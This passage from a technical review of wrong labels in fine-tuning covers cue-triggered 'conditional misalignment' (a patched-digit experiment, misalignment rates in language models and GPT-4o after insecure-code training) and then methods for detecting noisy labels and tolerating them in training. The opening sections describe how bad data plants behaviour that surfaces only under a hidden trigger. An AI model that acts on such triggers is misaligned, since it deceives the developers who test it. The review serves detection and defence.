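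The network first learned all ten digits from correct labels. The researchers then fine-tuned it on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in one corner and the wrong label "7". The fine-tuning data also included 2,000 correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. They then tested the network on new images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 with the patch, which those digits had never carried in training.

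| Data added to the 500 mislabelled images | Patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s classified as 7 |
|---|---|
| None | 9.8% |
| 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 | 60.5% |
| 9,000 more correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 | 6.2% |

Without the additional, correctly labelled images of 0 to 4, the network had learned to classify low digits as 7, and it did so for 83.5% of the low digits that had no patch. The additional images contradicted this rule, which left the patch as the best explanation for the wrong labels. The network then classified other digits with the patch as 7 too, but did so for at most 0.3% of images without it.

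Longer training can't explain the increase, because every run had the same number of steps. Adding clean images reduced the number of times the network trained on each mislabelled one from about 38 to about 8. The first two figures in the table are averages of 20 runs, and the third is an average of 5.

Clarke and colleagues found the same pattern in two small language models. In several experiments, a trait was rare or absent after training on the bad examples alone. When they added clean examples of the same task, the trait became common on prompts with a particular cue. In an experiment on misalignment, the rate with the cue rose from 6.7% to 15.7%, while the rate without it stayed near that of the untuned model. Adding general instruction data had a much weaker effect or none, and the pattern required a minimum number of bad examples no matter how much clean data there was.

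### A regression account

Clarke and colleagues illustrate how this could happen with ridge regression, a method that fits weights to data while penalising large weights. Each bad example contains the task and the cue, and shows the bad behaviour, which counts as 1. Each clean example contains only the task and counts as 0. The regression divides the blame for the bad behaviour into a part $t$ for the task and a part $k$ for the cue. With $n_p$ bad and $n_c$ clean examples, it minimises

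$$n_p(1-t-k)^2 + n_c\,t^2 + a\,t^2 + c\,k^2$$

The first two terms measure how badly the regression fits the examples, and the last two are the penalty. The task shapes the whole prompt and answer, whereas the cue may be a single word. A small change in the weights is therefore enough to tie the behaviour to the task, while tying it to the cue takes a larger one. This makes $a$ much smaller than $c$. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

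$$k = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a+n_c}}, \qquad \frac{t}{k} = \frac{c}{a+n_c}$$

Take 100 bad examples, with $a = 1$ and $c = 30$:

| Clean examples | Blame on the task ($t$) | Blame on the cue ($k$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| 30 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| 300 | 0.07 | 0.71 |
| 2,000 | 0.01 | 0.76 |

With no clean examples, the regression attributes almost all of the bad behaviour to the task. An unrelated question that contains the cue then produces hardly any bad behaviour, because the cue's weight is only 0.03. Adding 30 clean examples of the task splits the weight about evenly between the task and the cue. With 300, the cue's weight is ten times the task's, although the bad examples have not changed. Unrelated clean data doesn't contain the task, so it cannot reduce the task's weight, and $k$ stays at 0.03.

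For a dataset of fixed size, $k$ is highest when at most half of the examples are bad. Similarly, on some questions GPT-4o did the most harm when insecure code made up a middle share of its training data, but the regression probably doesn't explain this. It predicts almost no effect from bad data alone, whereas GPT-4o trained only on insecure code gave misaligned answers 65% of the time when the prompt suggested programming and 20% of the time otherwise.

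The regression also fails in some of the cases it was meant to explain. In one of the language models, a large enough number of bad examples had an effect even without any clean data. More bad and clean examples together should strengthen the effect, but in one experiment the rate fell from 70% to 26%. Clarke and colleagues therefore call the regression a simplified hypothesis.

Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, shows that models can become conditionally misaligned without any clean data in fine-tuning. Saxena fine-tuned three models only on harmful medical answers, with the same formatting instruction in every example. The models then gave misaligned answers 12.2% to 22.8% of the time with the instruction and at most 1.0% of the time without it. Rewording the instruction roughly halved the rate in one model. The separation was weaker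 for financial advice, with misalignment rates of 6% to 16% without the instruction.

This result is consistent with the regression if the cue is strong. An instruction that changes the form of every answer is much more prominent than a name or a small patch. If it were as prominent as the task, $a$ and $c$ would be equal, and the regression would attribute about half of the misbehaviour to the cue even without clean data. Training before the experiment had also taught the models to behave well without that instruction, which may have supplied the contrast.

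### Testing in the right contexts

Developers who have the training data can test for conditional misalignment by putting ordinary safety questions into the formats, system prompts and subject areas found in each part of the data, and reporting the results for each context separately. This needs fewer answers than a general test. In the earlier example, where the average rate was 0.44%, a thousand randomly chosen prompts would yield about four misaligned answers, while a hundred from the right context would yield 22.

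A cue can affect answers for reasons other than the bad data, so the untuned model and a control trained on clean data should receive the same prompts. When Mai and Kaczér trained a model on bad advice without safety data, they found that about 40% of its answers to cued questions were incoherent, mostly because it responded to the cue instead of the question. *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* argues that research on how traits spread has a similar weakness, because a difference between training and test contexts can look like a real change in the trait.

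Testing a separate model trained on each part of the dataset is useful but not enough. It can reveal misbehaviour in a model trained only on the insecure code that a standard test would miss if the code were diluted with other data. But in the digit experiment, the mislabelled images had little effect on other digits until clean images were added, so testing a model trained only on the mislabelled images would have missed the danger. Developers also need to test the model trained on the full mixture, using prompts that resemble its parts.

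This misbehaviour is harder for outside testers to find. Without the training data, they are unlikely to guess the cue that triggers it, as Dubiński and colleagues point out, and there are too many possible cues to try them all. A test that finds no misbehaviour therefore shows only that the model behaved well in the contexts tested.

### Ordinary label errors

In these experiments, a cue separated the bad examples from the good ones perfectly or almost perfectly. When Clarke and colleagues removed the cue from one of their language-model experiments, the effect disappeared in all nine versions they tried. Random errors have no such cue. A model trained on a dataset with 10% of its labels wrong at random should therefore lose some accuracy, as in the earlier experiments, but it has no obvious way to learn to misbehave only under a hidden condition.

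Systematic errors can coincide with a feature of the prompt by accident. One supplier may use its own template and also give poor answers, or one annotator may handle all the questions on a subject and repeat the same mistake. In BIRD, a text-to-SQL dataset, annotators repeatedly forgot to remove duplicates when counting, so a question that begins "How many" is a partial cue for a wrong query. None of these studies measured how often real errors coincide with such a feature, or how strong the link must be for misbehaviour to depend on the feature when some good answers share it.

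Honest mistakes are likely to make a model wrong in one context rather than malicious there, even with a clear cue. Wang and colleagues found almost no misalignment in coherent models trained on poor human answers, though they did not test for it using cues from the training data. A batch of harmful answers from a single source is a greater concern, because the source's style or subject could serve as the cue.

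Removing every bad answer would not solve the problem completely. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) describes models trained only on answers that were appropriate in their own setting, so a reviewer checking the examples one at a time would have found nothing to correct. The models carried the same behaviour into settings where it was wrong. On a test about gender equality, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4% before fine-tuning to 29.2–51.1% afterwards.

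## Finding, removing and correcting wrong labels before training

A developer who suspects that a dataset contains wrong labels can look for them before training and delete or correct them. Having experts check the labels is the most reliable method, but it is slow, so most research tries to automate the search. This is difficult mainly because hard questions often show the same signs as wrong labels.

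### Signals that a label is wrong

| Signal | What the method does | Wrong labels it misses | Correct labels it flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| High training loss | Looks for labels to which the model gives a low probability during training | Errors that follow a pattern, or that the model has already memorised | Rare or difficult examples |
| Disagreement with the model's own answer | Has the model answer without seeing the label | Mistakes the model would make too | Questions the model gets wrong |
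| Disagreement among several models | Compares the answers of different models | Mistakes the models share | Questions with several good answers |
| Disagreement with similar examples | Compares the label with those of the most similar prompts | A mistake repeated across a whole topic | Prompts in which one changed word reverses the answer |
| Failed check by code or calculation | Runs the program or redoes the sum | Faulty steps that reach the right result, and code that answers a different question | Correct answers in an unexpected format |

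Two well-known detectors for classification use the first two signals. Dataset Cartography trains one model for several epochs and averages the probability it gives each label along the way. Labels whose average stays low are suspect. Confident Learning splits the data into parts, trains on all but one and predicts the labels of the part left out, so the model cannot have memorised the labels it is judging. It then sets a threshold for each class $k$:

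$$t_k = \frac{1}{|X_k|}\sum_{x \in X_k} \hat p(k \mid x)$$

Here $X_k$ is the set of examples labelled $k$, and $\hat p(k \mid x)$ is the predicted probability of that class. If the model gives "positive" an average probability of 0.7 on reviews labelled positive, a review labelled "negative" is suspect when the model gives "positive" a probability above 0.7.

In *Data filtering methods for training language models*, Shevchenko and Bruches (2026) tested both detectors on three Russian text datasets, using a BERT-type classifier. They compared each filtered dataset with the full one and with a copy from which they had removed the same number of examples at random. The scores are macro F1, which gives every class equal weight.

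| Dataset (training examples) | Detector | Share removed | Change from full data | Difference from random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions (49,123) | Confident Learning | 3.8% | −0.33 | −0.05 |
| | Dataset Cartography | 9.3% | −0.93 | +0.23 |
| Grammatical acceptability (8,524) | Confident Learning | 18.4% | −3.73 | +1.66 |
| | Dataset Cartography | 14.5% | −1.97 | +1.41 |
| Logical entailment (2,337) | Confident Learning | 35.5% | +1.34 | +13.48 |
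| | Dataset Cartography | 11.0% | −0.03 | +5.90 |

Training on filtered data beat training on the full dataset in only one of six cases. That gain of 1.3 points came from a single run and a test of about 290 examples, so it could easily be chance. Removing the examples that the detectors flagged usually worked better than removing examples at random, which suggests that the flagged examples were less useful than average. They weren't necessarily mislabelled, though, and nobody checked them by hand. In the acceptability data, 1,289 of the 1,567 examples that Confident Learning removed belonged to the smaller class, unacceptable sentences. A model is less confident about a class when it sees fewer examples of it, and the detector may have flagged correct labels for this reason.

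*How Much Noise Can BERT Handle?* (2026) used encyclopaedia sentences labelled as simple or complex, and includes a manual check of those that three different detectors had all flagged. Only 20% of the flagged English sentences and 26% of the French ones had the wrong label. Most of the others were fragments without a full clause or otherwise unusual text. Removing fragments may well be sensible, but a developer who counted every flag as an error would have overestimated the noise rate by a factor of four or five.

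Checking labels with a second model helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. In the data that Khan and Misri used, one language model wrote a message to fit an intended answer, then read the message again without that answer and chose from the options. An example was kept only if the two answers matched. This check misses any mistake that the model makes both times, and all the test-set labels that a model from another family later disputed had passed it.

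Agreement among a single model's repeated answers has the same weakness. *MILES* (2026) found that GPT-4.1-mini's majority answers were more accurate on questions where its attempts agreed than on the full set. However, *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the share of questions with a wrong majority answer rises sharply with difficulty. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out that consensus among a model's own answers does not independently guarantee that they are correct. Running code or redoing a calculation provides independent evidence, but only for tasks with a checkable result.

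### RobustFT

RobustFT, the method that Luo and colleagues propose, combines several of these signals and rewrites suspect labels instead of just deleting them. It needs no model other than the one being trained:

1. **Base answer.** The untuned model answers every training question without seeing the label.
2. **Reasoned answer.** The model works through the question step by step, criticises its own working and tries again, for several rounds.
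3. **Consistency check.** A checker compares the label with both answers. If they are consistent, the example is trusted; otherwise it is suspect.
4. **Retrieval.** For each suspect question, an encoder finds the most similar trusted questions, three by default.
5. **Relabelling.** The model answers the suspect question again with those trusted examples in its prompt. A review step then combines this answer with the reasoned answer from step 2 into a new label.
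6. **Confidence filter.** RobustFT keeps the half of the relabelled examples on which the model was most confident, and trains on these together with the trusted ones.

The score in step 6, which Luo and colleagues call entropy, is the average of $-\log p$ over the tokens of the answer from step 5. This is the SFT loss computed on the model's own answer. Once an example is suspect, its original label has no further influence, because the review step does not use it.

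These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B. The third column is for a model trained on its own answers to all the questions. Its score is the same at every noise rate because this training doesn't use the original labels.

| Test | Untuned | Trained on its own answers | RobustFT, 30% wrong | RobustFT, 50% wrong | RobustFT, 70% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 65.3 | 64.7 | 68.2 | 68.0 | 67.6 |
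| ARC | 82.7 | 82.1 | 84.9 | 84.7 | 84.1 |
| PubMedQA | 72.0 | 71.8 | 75.8 | 75.6 | 75.0 |
| DROP | 87.2 | 86.8 | 90.3 | 88.5 | 87.9 |
| FPB | 75.5 | 82.8 | 84.4 | 80.5 | 76.2 |

RobustFT beat the untuned model in all 15 cases, whereas plain SFT on the same data usually made the model worse. (The last figure for FPB is doubtful. Another table in the paper gives 73.2, which would be below the untuned score.)

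Luo and colleagues also let the model select its own training data without the rest of the procedure. This was better than no filtering in 9 of the 15 cases, worse in 5 and equal in 1. At 70% noise, it raised accuracy on ARC from 47.5% to 62.6% but lowered it on PubMedQA from 32.8% to 22.6%. In 14 of the 15 cases, the model still scored lower than it had before fine-tuning. Luo and colleagues conclude that language models have little ability to detect noise unaided, although the comparison with no filtering is more mixed than this suggests.

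### How much of RobustFT's gain comes from the dataset

On MMLU at 70% noise, RobustFT scored 30.3 points higher than plain SFT, and the original model without fine-tuning scored 28.0 points higher than plain SFT. At 30% noise, these leads were 8.7 and 5.8 points. RobustFT therefore improved on the original model by 2 to 3 points, and most of its advantage over plain SFT came from avoiding the damage that plain SFT did to the model.

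Even that improvement may have little to do with the labels. If the checker accepts an example only when the label matches both of the model's answers, every label in the final dataset either matches the model's own answers or was generated by the model. This would explain why MMLU accuracy hardly changed as the noise rate rose from 30% to 70%. On FPB, ignoring the labels altogether gave 82.8%, better than RobustFT at 50% and 70% noise.

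The ablations, in which Luo and colleagues removed one component at a time, point the other way:

| Component removed | MMLU, 30% wrong | MMLU, 50% wrong | MMLU, 70% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.2 | 68.0 | 67.6 |
| Consistency check | 65.3 | 65.0 | 64.9 |
| Confidence filter | 65.7 | 65.1 | 64.6 |
| Reasoned answers | 67.4 | 67.2 | 66.9 |
| Retrieved examples | 67.7 | 67.7 | 67.0 |
| Review step | 68.0 | 67.7 | 67.1 |

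Without the consistency check, accuracy fell back to the untuned level. The check is the only step that compares the model's answers with the original labels, so the labels do seem to help, probably by showing which answers are right. Even in very noisy data, a match is good evidence that an answer is right, because a random wrong label seldom matches the model's answer. The confidence filter matters about as much, and the retrieval and reasoning steps add less than a point each.

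A useful test would be to run the same procedure on unlabeled questions, keeping only the model's most confident reasoned answers. If that also reached 68%, the method would be self-training rather than noise removal.

RobustFT is therefore best suited to tasks the model already does fairly well. It is likely to cause trouble when a developer wants to teach the model new facts, because the check can't distinguish a correct label that the model doesn't know from a wrong one. The check will mark the correct label as suspect, and step 5 will probably replace it with a guess.

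### Delora

If a model picks its own training examples by their training loss, an early mistake in the selection changes the model, which distorts the next selection. *Weed Out, Then Harvest* (Yuan, Chen and Zhang, 2025) addresses this problem with Delora, a method that trains a separate detector for wrong labels before training the classifier.

The detector attaches two LoRA modules to one language model. The clean module should learn the correct labels, and the noisy module the wrong ones. An example counts as clean if its label has a lower loss under the clean module than under the noisy one, so nobody has to choose a loss threshold.

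To make the modules specialise, Delora relies on the tendency of networks to learn correct labels before memorising random errors. It adds a penalty on how far each module's weights move from one epoch to the next:

$$t^{h_1}\,\lVert \Delta w_c^{t} - \Delta w_c^{t-1}\rVert + t^{-h_2}\,\lVert \Delta w_n^{t} - \Delta w_n^{t-1}\rVert$$

where $t$ is the epoch, $\Delta w_c$ and $\Delta w_n$ are the weights of the clean and noisy modules, and $h_1$ and $h_2$ are positive constants. The clean module can move freely at first and slows down later, while the noisy module does the opposite. Two modules without these penalties were useless: accuracy on Trec, which sorts questions into six types, was 82.3%, compared with 95.2% for ordinary training.

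Delora also relies on GPT-4o. To train its detector, it treats examples as clean when GPT-4o agrees with the dataset's label, and creates wrong ones by flipping labels at random. After detection, GPT-4o relabels the suspect examples, using clean ones as a guide. The final classifier then learns from both the clean and the relabelled examples, with a loss function that is more tolerant of errors for the relabelled ones.

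Yuan and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.1 8B and random label errors. The task in SST-2 and SST-5 is to classify the sentiment of film reviews, into two and five classes respectively.

| Dataset | Wrong labels | Kept labels that are correct, low-loss selection | Kept labels that are correct, Delora | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, Delora | Accuracy, clean-data control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
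| Trec | 20% | 81.2 | 99.5 | 95.2 | 98.5 | 98.6 |
| | 40% | 60.2 | 99.3 | 90.2 | 97.6 | 98.6 |
| SST-5 | 20% | 80.8 | 98.1 | 54.1 | 57.4 | 58.1 |
| | 40% | 59.8 | 96.4 | 49.6 | 55.6 | 58.1 |
| SST-2 | 20% | 80.9 | over 99.9 | 86.4 | 96.5 | 97.0 |
| | 40% | 59.8 | over 99.9 | 64.6 | 95.8 | 97.0 |

Delora came within about 2.5 points of the control trained on clean data every time. It caught about 93% of the wrong labels on SST-5 at 20% noise, judging by its detection figures, but also flagged 13% of the correct ones.

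The comparison with low-loss selection looks less convincing. At 20% noise, 80% of the labels are correct before any selection, so low-loss selection, which kept a set that was 81% correct, did hardly better than random choice. If models learn correct labels first, loss should separate them from random errors better than this. The baseline may have used losses measured after the model had memorised the errors.

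GPT-4o's role in the method raises the same question as RobustFT's self-relabelling. On Trec, GPT-4o alone scored only 71.4%, so Delora's 98.5% must come mostly from the dataset. On SST-5, however, GPT-4o scored 70.5%, well above even the clean-data control, so anyone able to use it could skip the fine-tuning. When 60% of the Trec labels were wrong and every error moved a label to the next class, Delora scored 72.0%, close to GPT-4o's score. Under those conditions, most examples in each class have the same wrong label, so a method needs information from outside the dataset to tell which labels are correct.

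Delora also raised accuracy on three datasets with real labeling errors: from 49.8% to 60.1% on Hausa texts (50% of labels wrong), from 67.0% to 78.6% on Yorùbá texts (33% wrong) and from 65.8% to 76.3% on AlleNoise, which has 5,692 categories (15% wrong). GPT-4o's knowledge could account for much of the gain, because Yuan and colleagues report neither GPT-4o's own accuracy on these datasets nor a control trained on clean data.

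In an ablation by Yuan and colleagues, correcting suspect labels gave higher accuracy than deleting the examples. On Trec with 40% random noise, accuracy was 97.6% with relabelling by GPT-4o and 94.3% with deletion. When the errors instead moved labels to the next class, the figures were 97.4% and 91.5%.

### Wrong answers in longer text

Delora chooses among a fixed set of classes, and Yuan and colleagues tested it only on classification. The only error in a long answer may be a single wrong number, which a score for the whole text can easily miss.

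Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, measure this problem with methods that trace a model's behaviour back to its training examples. The developer needs some trusted questions with verified answers. For each training example, the method estimates what one more training step on it would do to the model's behaviour on those questions. If $B(q)$ measures the behaviour on a trusted question $q$, $\ell(z)$ is the loss on training example $z$ and $\eta$ is the step size, the change is approximately

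$$-\eta\,\nabla B(q) \cdot \nabla \ell(z)$$

An example is suspect if training on it would make correct answers to the trusted questions less likely. The result depends heavily on what $B$ measures. Li and colleagues took science questions with written explanations, gave some a wrong answer and others an explanation that didn't match the question, and fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the data. They scored each ranking by its average precision, which is 1 if all the bad examples come first and roughly equals their share of the data if the order is random.

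The methods scored between 0.64 and 0.94 at finding wrong answers when $B$ measured only the answer token, but 0.11 to 0.13 when it measured the explanation. At finding mismatched explanations, one method scored higher when $B$ measured the explanation (0.60) than when it measured the answer's margin over its closest alternative (0.24). Averaging the loss over the whole response, a common default, dilutes the signal from a wrong answer because the answer is only a small part of the text. A developer therefore has to know what kind of error to look for when choosing $B$.

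In a further test, some training examples taught the model to answer wrongly when a trigger appeared in a certain context. Removing the 10% that ranked highest cut the success rate of the trigger from 80.9% to about 5%, with little change in ordinary accuracy. This is better evidence than a detection score, because retraining confirmed that the removed examples had caused the behaviour. (Similar methods can find examples that weaken a model's safety while looking harmless, as *Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports.)

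These tests still used multiple-choice questions, so the answer was a single identifiable token. Legal advice or a medical summary has no such token, so the developer would have to mark the important words in the trusted answers. Relabelling long answers is also at an early stage. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) replaces a label during training when the majority answer differs from it, keeps gaining probability and stays consistent, but does so in reinforcement learning on problems with short final answers.

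### What a filter leaves behind

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 examples, 20% of them wrong, and a detector catches 80% of the wrong ones but also discards 10% of the right ones. It removes 1,600 of the 2,000 wrong examples and 800 of the 8,000 right ones. That leaves 7,600 examples, of which 400, or 5.3%, are wrong. In general, if the noise rate is $e$, the detector catches a share $c$ of the wrong examples and it discards a share $d$ of the right ones, the new noise rate is

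$$e' = \frac{e(1-c)}{e(1-c) + (1-e)(1-d)}$$

This looks like a good bargain, but it hides which examples are gone. Suppose 2,000 of the questions are hard and 8,000 easy, with 20% wrong in each group. A detector that relies on the model's own answers will tend to discard correct labels on hard questions, and it may also miss wrong labels there, because the model doesn't know the answer. Every filtered dataset in this table has 7,600 examples, 5.3% of them wrong:

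| | Easy examples left | Share wrong | Hard examples left | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 8,000 | 20% | 2,000 | 20% |
| Detector's mistakes spread evenly | 6,080 | 5.3% | 1,520 | 5.3% |
| All discarded right examples are hard | 6,720 | 4.8% | 880 | 9.1% |
| All discarded right examples and all missed errors are hard | 6,400 | 0% | 1,200 | 33% |

In the last case, filtering removes half of the correct hard examples and raises the noise rate on hard questions from 20% to 33%. The labels get worse on the questions the model most needs to learn, even though they get cleaner on those it can already answer. Accuracy would still improve on a test made up mostly of easy questions.

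Losing hard examples can reduce accuracy. *SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task* (2026) compared translation models trained on equal amounts of data that had all passed the same quality checks. Models trained only on hard examples translated 89.9% of specialised terms correctly, compared with 78.7% for those trained without any. A mixture in which a quarter of the examples were hard achieved 71% of that gain, so keeping some hard examples may matter more than keeping them all. Similarly, *SWE-Master* (2026) trained a programming model on correct solutions and raised its success rate from 54.2% to 57.8% by leaving out problems on which every attempt had succeeded or every attempt had failed.

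The errors a filter misses are also likely to be the more harmful kind, because plausible mistakes are harder to detect than random ones and, as Khan and Misri found, reduce accuracy more.

Relabelling the 2,400 flagged examples would keep the hard questions in the dataset, but about 95% of the new labels would have to be right to match the 5.3% error rate that deletion achieves. If 70% were right, the full 10,000 examples would contain 1,120 errors, or 11.2%.

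Experts could instead check the flagged examples and correct any wrong labels. Two in three checks would find an error, compared with one in five if the experts chose examples at random. After 2,400 checks, the dataset would still have all 10,000 examples, and 4% of them would be wrong. The developer could then estimate how many errors the detector had missed by having experts check 300 random unflagged examples, which would contain about 16 errors.

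## Training methods that tolerate wrong labels

Data cleaning misses some wrong labels and discards some correct ones. A developer can instead keep the whole dataset and change the training so that wrong labels do less damage. Most of these methods give less weight to labels to which the model assigns a low probability, so the model also learns less from any of those labels that are correct.

### Losses that discount surprising labels

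A language model computes a score, or logit, for every possible token and converts the scores into probabilities. Under cross-entropy loss, the gradient that raises the logit of an example's label has size $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that label. The least likely labels therefore produce the largest gradients, and wrong labels are often among them.

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, study a family of losses that changes this:

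$$f_\alpha(p) = \frac{1-p^\alpha}{\alpha}, \qquad w_\alpha(p) = p^\alpha(1-p)$$

Here $f_\alpha$ is the loss and $w_\alpha$ is the force on the label's logit. As $\alpha$ approaches 0, the loss becomes cross-entropy, $-\log p$. At $\alpha = 1$ it is the probability loss, $1-p$, which trains the model exactly as $-p$ would. For $\alpha$ from 0 to 1, the loss has the same formula as generalized cross-entropy, a loss for noisy labels that *Learning Sign Language Recognition under Label Noise* (2026) describes.

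| Loss | Formula | Force at p = 0.01 | Force at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −log p | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| Generalized cross-entropy, α = 0.5 | 2(1 − √p) | 0.099 | 0.095 |
| Probability loss | 1 − p | 0.0099 | 0.090 |

Under cross-entropy, a label to which the model assigns probability 0.01 produces a gradient on its logit about ten times as large as a label assigned 0.9. With $\alpha = 0.5$ the two gradients are about equal, and under the probability loss the unlikely label's gradient is about a ninth as large. Like the confidence loss in OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments, the last two losses let the model's own predictions count against the label.

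With unlimited data, cross-entropy makes the model reproduce the share $q(y)$ of labels that give each answer. Minimising the average of $f_\alpha$ for $\alpha$ below 1 gives

$$p(y) \propto q(y)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

which is what ordinary training would give if the user then sampled at temperature $1-\alpha$. On a yes/no question with 40% of labels wrong, the correct answer gets a probability of 0.60 under cross-entropy, 0.69 with $\alpha = 0.5$ and 1 under the probability loss. The top choice is the same each time, so none of these losses helps when a wrong answer is the most common label. They can improve the top choice only because real data is limited, for instance if the model memorises fewer individual errors.

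### What happens when the surprising label is correct

Li and colleagues compared the losses on tasks that the models knew well, partly or hardly at all. The second column below gives the average probability that the untuned model assigned to the tokens of the training answers.

| Task and model | Average probability | Untuned | Cross-entropy | Probability loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.81 | 20.2 | 22.7 | 36.5 |
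| Medicine, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.53 | 21.9 | 47.2 | 45.9 |
| Word puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.07 | 0.0 | 35.2 | 0.0 |

All four models tested on mathematics scored 4 to 16 points higher with the probability loss. In medicine, scores with the two losses were within 2 points of each other. Discounting surprising labels did harm on the puzzles, in which the model has to read words drawn in keyboard characters. The training answers were correct, but the models found them so unlikely that the probability loss gave them almost no weight, and all four models scored zero. When Li and colleagues varied $\alpha$, accuracy in mathematics rose until $\alpha$ reached about 1 and then levelled off, while accuracy on the puzzles was highest at 0.1, the lowest value they tried.

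A simpler method worked about as well in mathematics. Cross-entropy that skipped every token with a probability below 0.2 brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B to 38.2%. The gain seems to come from not learning the unlikely tokens, but it's unclear how many of them were wrong. Some may have been correct steps in a style unfamiliar to the model, and training on those can also do harm. The experiments did not vary the share of wrong labels.

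The test method also favours the probability loss. Li and colleagues sampled the mathematics answers at temperature 1, which gives an advantage to a model that concentrates its probability on its top choice. Yu and colleagues compared the same two losses on reasoning traces, and their results suggest that this advantage matters. With the probability loss, Qwen3-4B's average accuracy rose from 42.8% to 44.1%, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 69.6% to 62.5%. Lowering the sampling temperature after ordinary training might achieve part of the gain.

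Yu and colleagues also trained four models with each loss, separately on traces that reached correct answers and on traces that reached wrong ones. Training on the wrong-answer traces instead of the correct ones lowered mathematics scores by an average of 1.0 point with cross-entropy and 0.8 with the probability loss. This is a weak test because the wrong-answer traces did little harm even with cross-entropy, but it gives no sign that the probability loss protects a model from faulty reasoning.

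Other methods use cross-entropy for part of the loss or part of training. Symmetric cross-entropy keeps the ordinary loss and adds a multiple of $1-p$, so a label the model finds unlikely still has a strong effect. *NLKI* (2025), which trains small models to answer questions about images, uses plain cross-entropy for two epochs before switching to a noise-tolerant loss. This gives the model some time to learn correct answers that it first found unlikely.

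### Failure on long reasoning traces

The advantage of the probability loss in mathematics disappears as the training solutions get longer. Yu and colleagues compared short solutions averaging 426 tokens, medium ones averaging 1,337 and long ones averaging 9,062. These are average scores on five mathematics benchmarks, with cross-entropy (CE) and the probability loss (PL):

| Student | Short: CE | Short: PL | Medium: CE | Medium: PL | Long: CE | Long: PL |
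|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 22.8 | 37.4 | 42.8 | 44.1 | 45.6 | 40.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 29.3 | 43.0 | 47.5 | 48.4 | 56.1 | 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.9 | 33.9 | 39.2 | 39.6 | 46.4 | 17.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.3 | 21.8 | 29.2 | 29.6 | 30.3 | 23.3 |

Long traces contain many words such as "wait" and "alternatively", where the solver doubts a result or tries another approach. Yu and colleagues argue that these turns are hard for a model to predict, so the probability loss fails to teach them. Two of the student models also seemed not to learn when to stop. Qwen2.5-7B wrote about 29,000 tokens per answer after training on long traces with the probability loss, compared with 14,000 after cross-entropy. But Qwen3-4B wrote only half as much with the probability loss as with cross-entropy and still lost 5 points, so overlong answers do not fully explain the lower scores.

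The datasets differed in source as well as length, with the short solutions coming from NuminaMath and the long ones from Qwen3-4B. The researchers also did not tune the training settings separately for each loss. Still, every student model scored best when trained on long traces with cross-entropy, so these results give a developer who has good long traces no reason to switch to another loss.

### Learning which annotators to trust

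If the dataset records who wrote each label, training can discount unreliable annotators instead of surprising labels in general. REALM, the method of Ghiasvand and colleagues, gives annotator $i$ a reliability $\beta_i$ between 0 and 1 and treats each label as a mixture of the model's prediction and a random guess among $K$ options:

$$P(\text{label} = y) = \beta_i\,p(y) + \frac{1-\beta_i}{K}$$

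Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability and learns the annotators' reliabilities along with the model's weights. On a four-option question, a label that the model gives a probability of 0.01 exerts a force of 0.43 if its annotator has a reliability of 0.95, but only 0.04 if the reliability is 0.5. The model can therefore still learn from a surprising label if the annotator is reliable.

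On the crowd workers' labels for personal attacks, the method raised the 250-million-parameter Flan-T5's accuracy to 93.5%, closing about three quarters of the gap between ordinary fine-tuning and training on the reference labels. It made almost no difference on a dataset whose trained annotators were all about equally good. With simulated errors, it beat ordinary fine-tuning in 152 of 162 comparisons, by 5 points on average.

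The largest gain was on PIQA, the two-option physics test. With 63% of labels wrong, accuracy rose from 26.3% to 76.5%, almost as high as with clean labels. Two of the three simulated annotators were wrong 90% of the time, so a model that reversed every correct answer would have matched most of the labels. The method probably relied on Flan-T5's existing knowledge to identify the reliable annotator. It could fail on an unfamiliar task where most annotators share a misconception, and it works only on tasks with a fixed set of answers.

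### Dropping suspect examples during training

Reweighting multiplies each example's loss by a weight that can change during training. Zhao, Fard and Wu (2025), in *MANTRA*, use the simplest version, in which every example starts with a weight of 1 and suspect examples later drop to 0:

1. The model trains on everything for three epochs when learning to summarise code, or five when learning to classify commits (recorded changes to software) by purpose.
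2. A Gaussian mixture model, which describes a set of numbers as several overlapping bell curves, groups the examples by their loss. A statistical criterion chooses the number of groups by weighing fit against complexity.
3. Training continues without the examples whose losses remain high.

The method relies on the model learning correct labels before it memorises errors. With 5% noise, CodeBERT's average loss on code summaries fell from 4.86 to 2.05 over ten epochs for clean examples, but only from 5.36 to 4.00 for corrupted ones.

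The researchers replaced code summaries with random tokens and commit labels with random alternatives. The table shows how many more points MANTRA scored than ordinary fine-tuning at each noise rate, in BLEU for summaries and F1 for commits.

| Model | Summaries: 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% | Commits: 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | +0.1 | 0.0 | +0.2 | +0.5 | −1.5 | +1.4 | +7.4 | +0.1 |
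| CodeT5+ | −0.2 | +1.1 | +1.1 | +0.9 | −0.3 | +2.9 | +7.0 | +6.2 |
| CodeLlama 7B | −2.5 | −0.7 | −0.1 | −0.2 | +3.2 | +11.4 | +12.0 | +9.6 |
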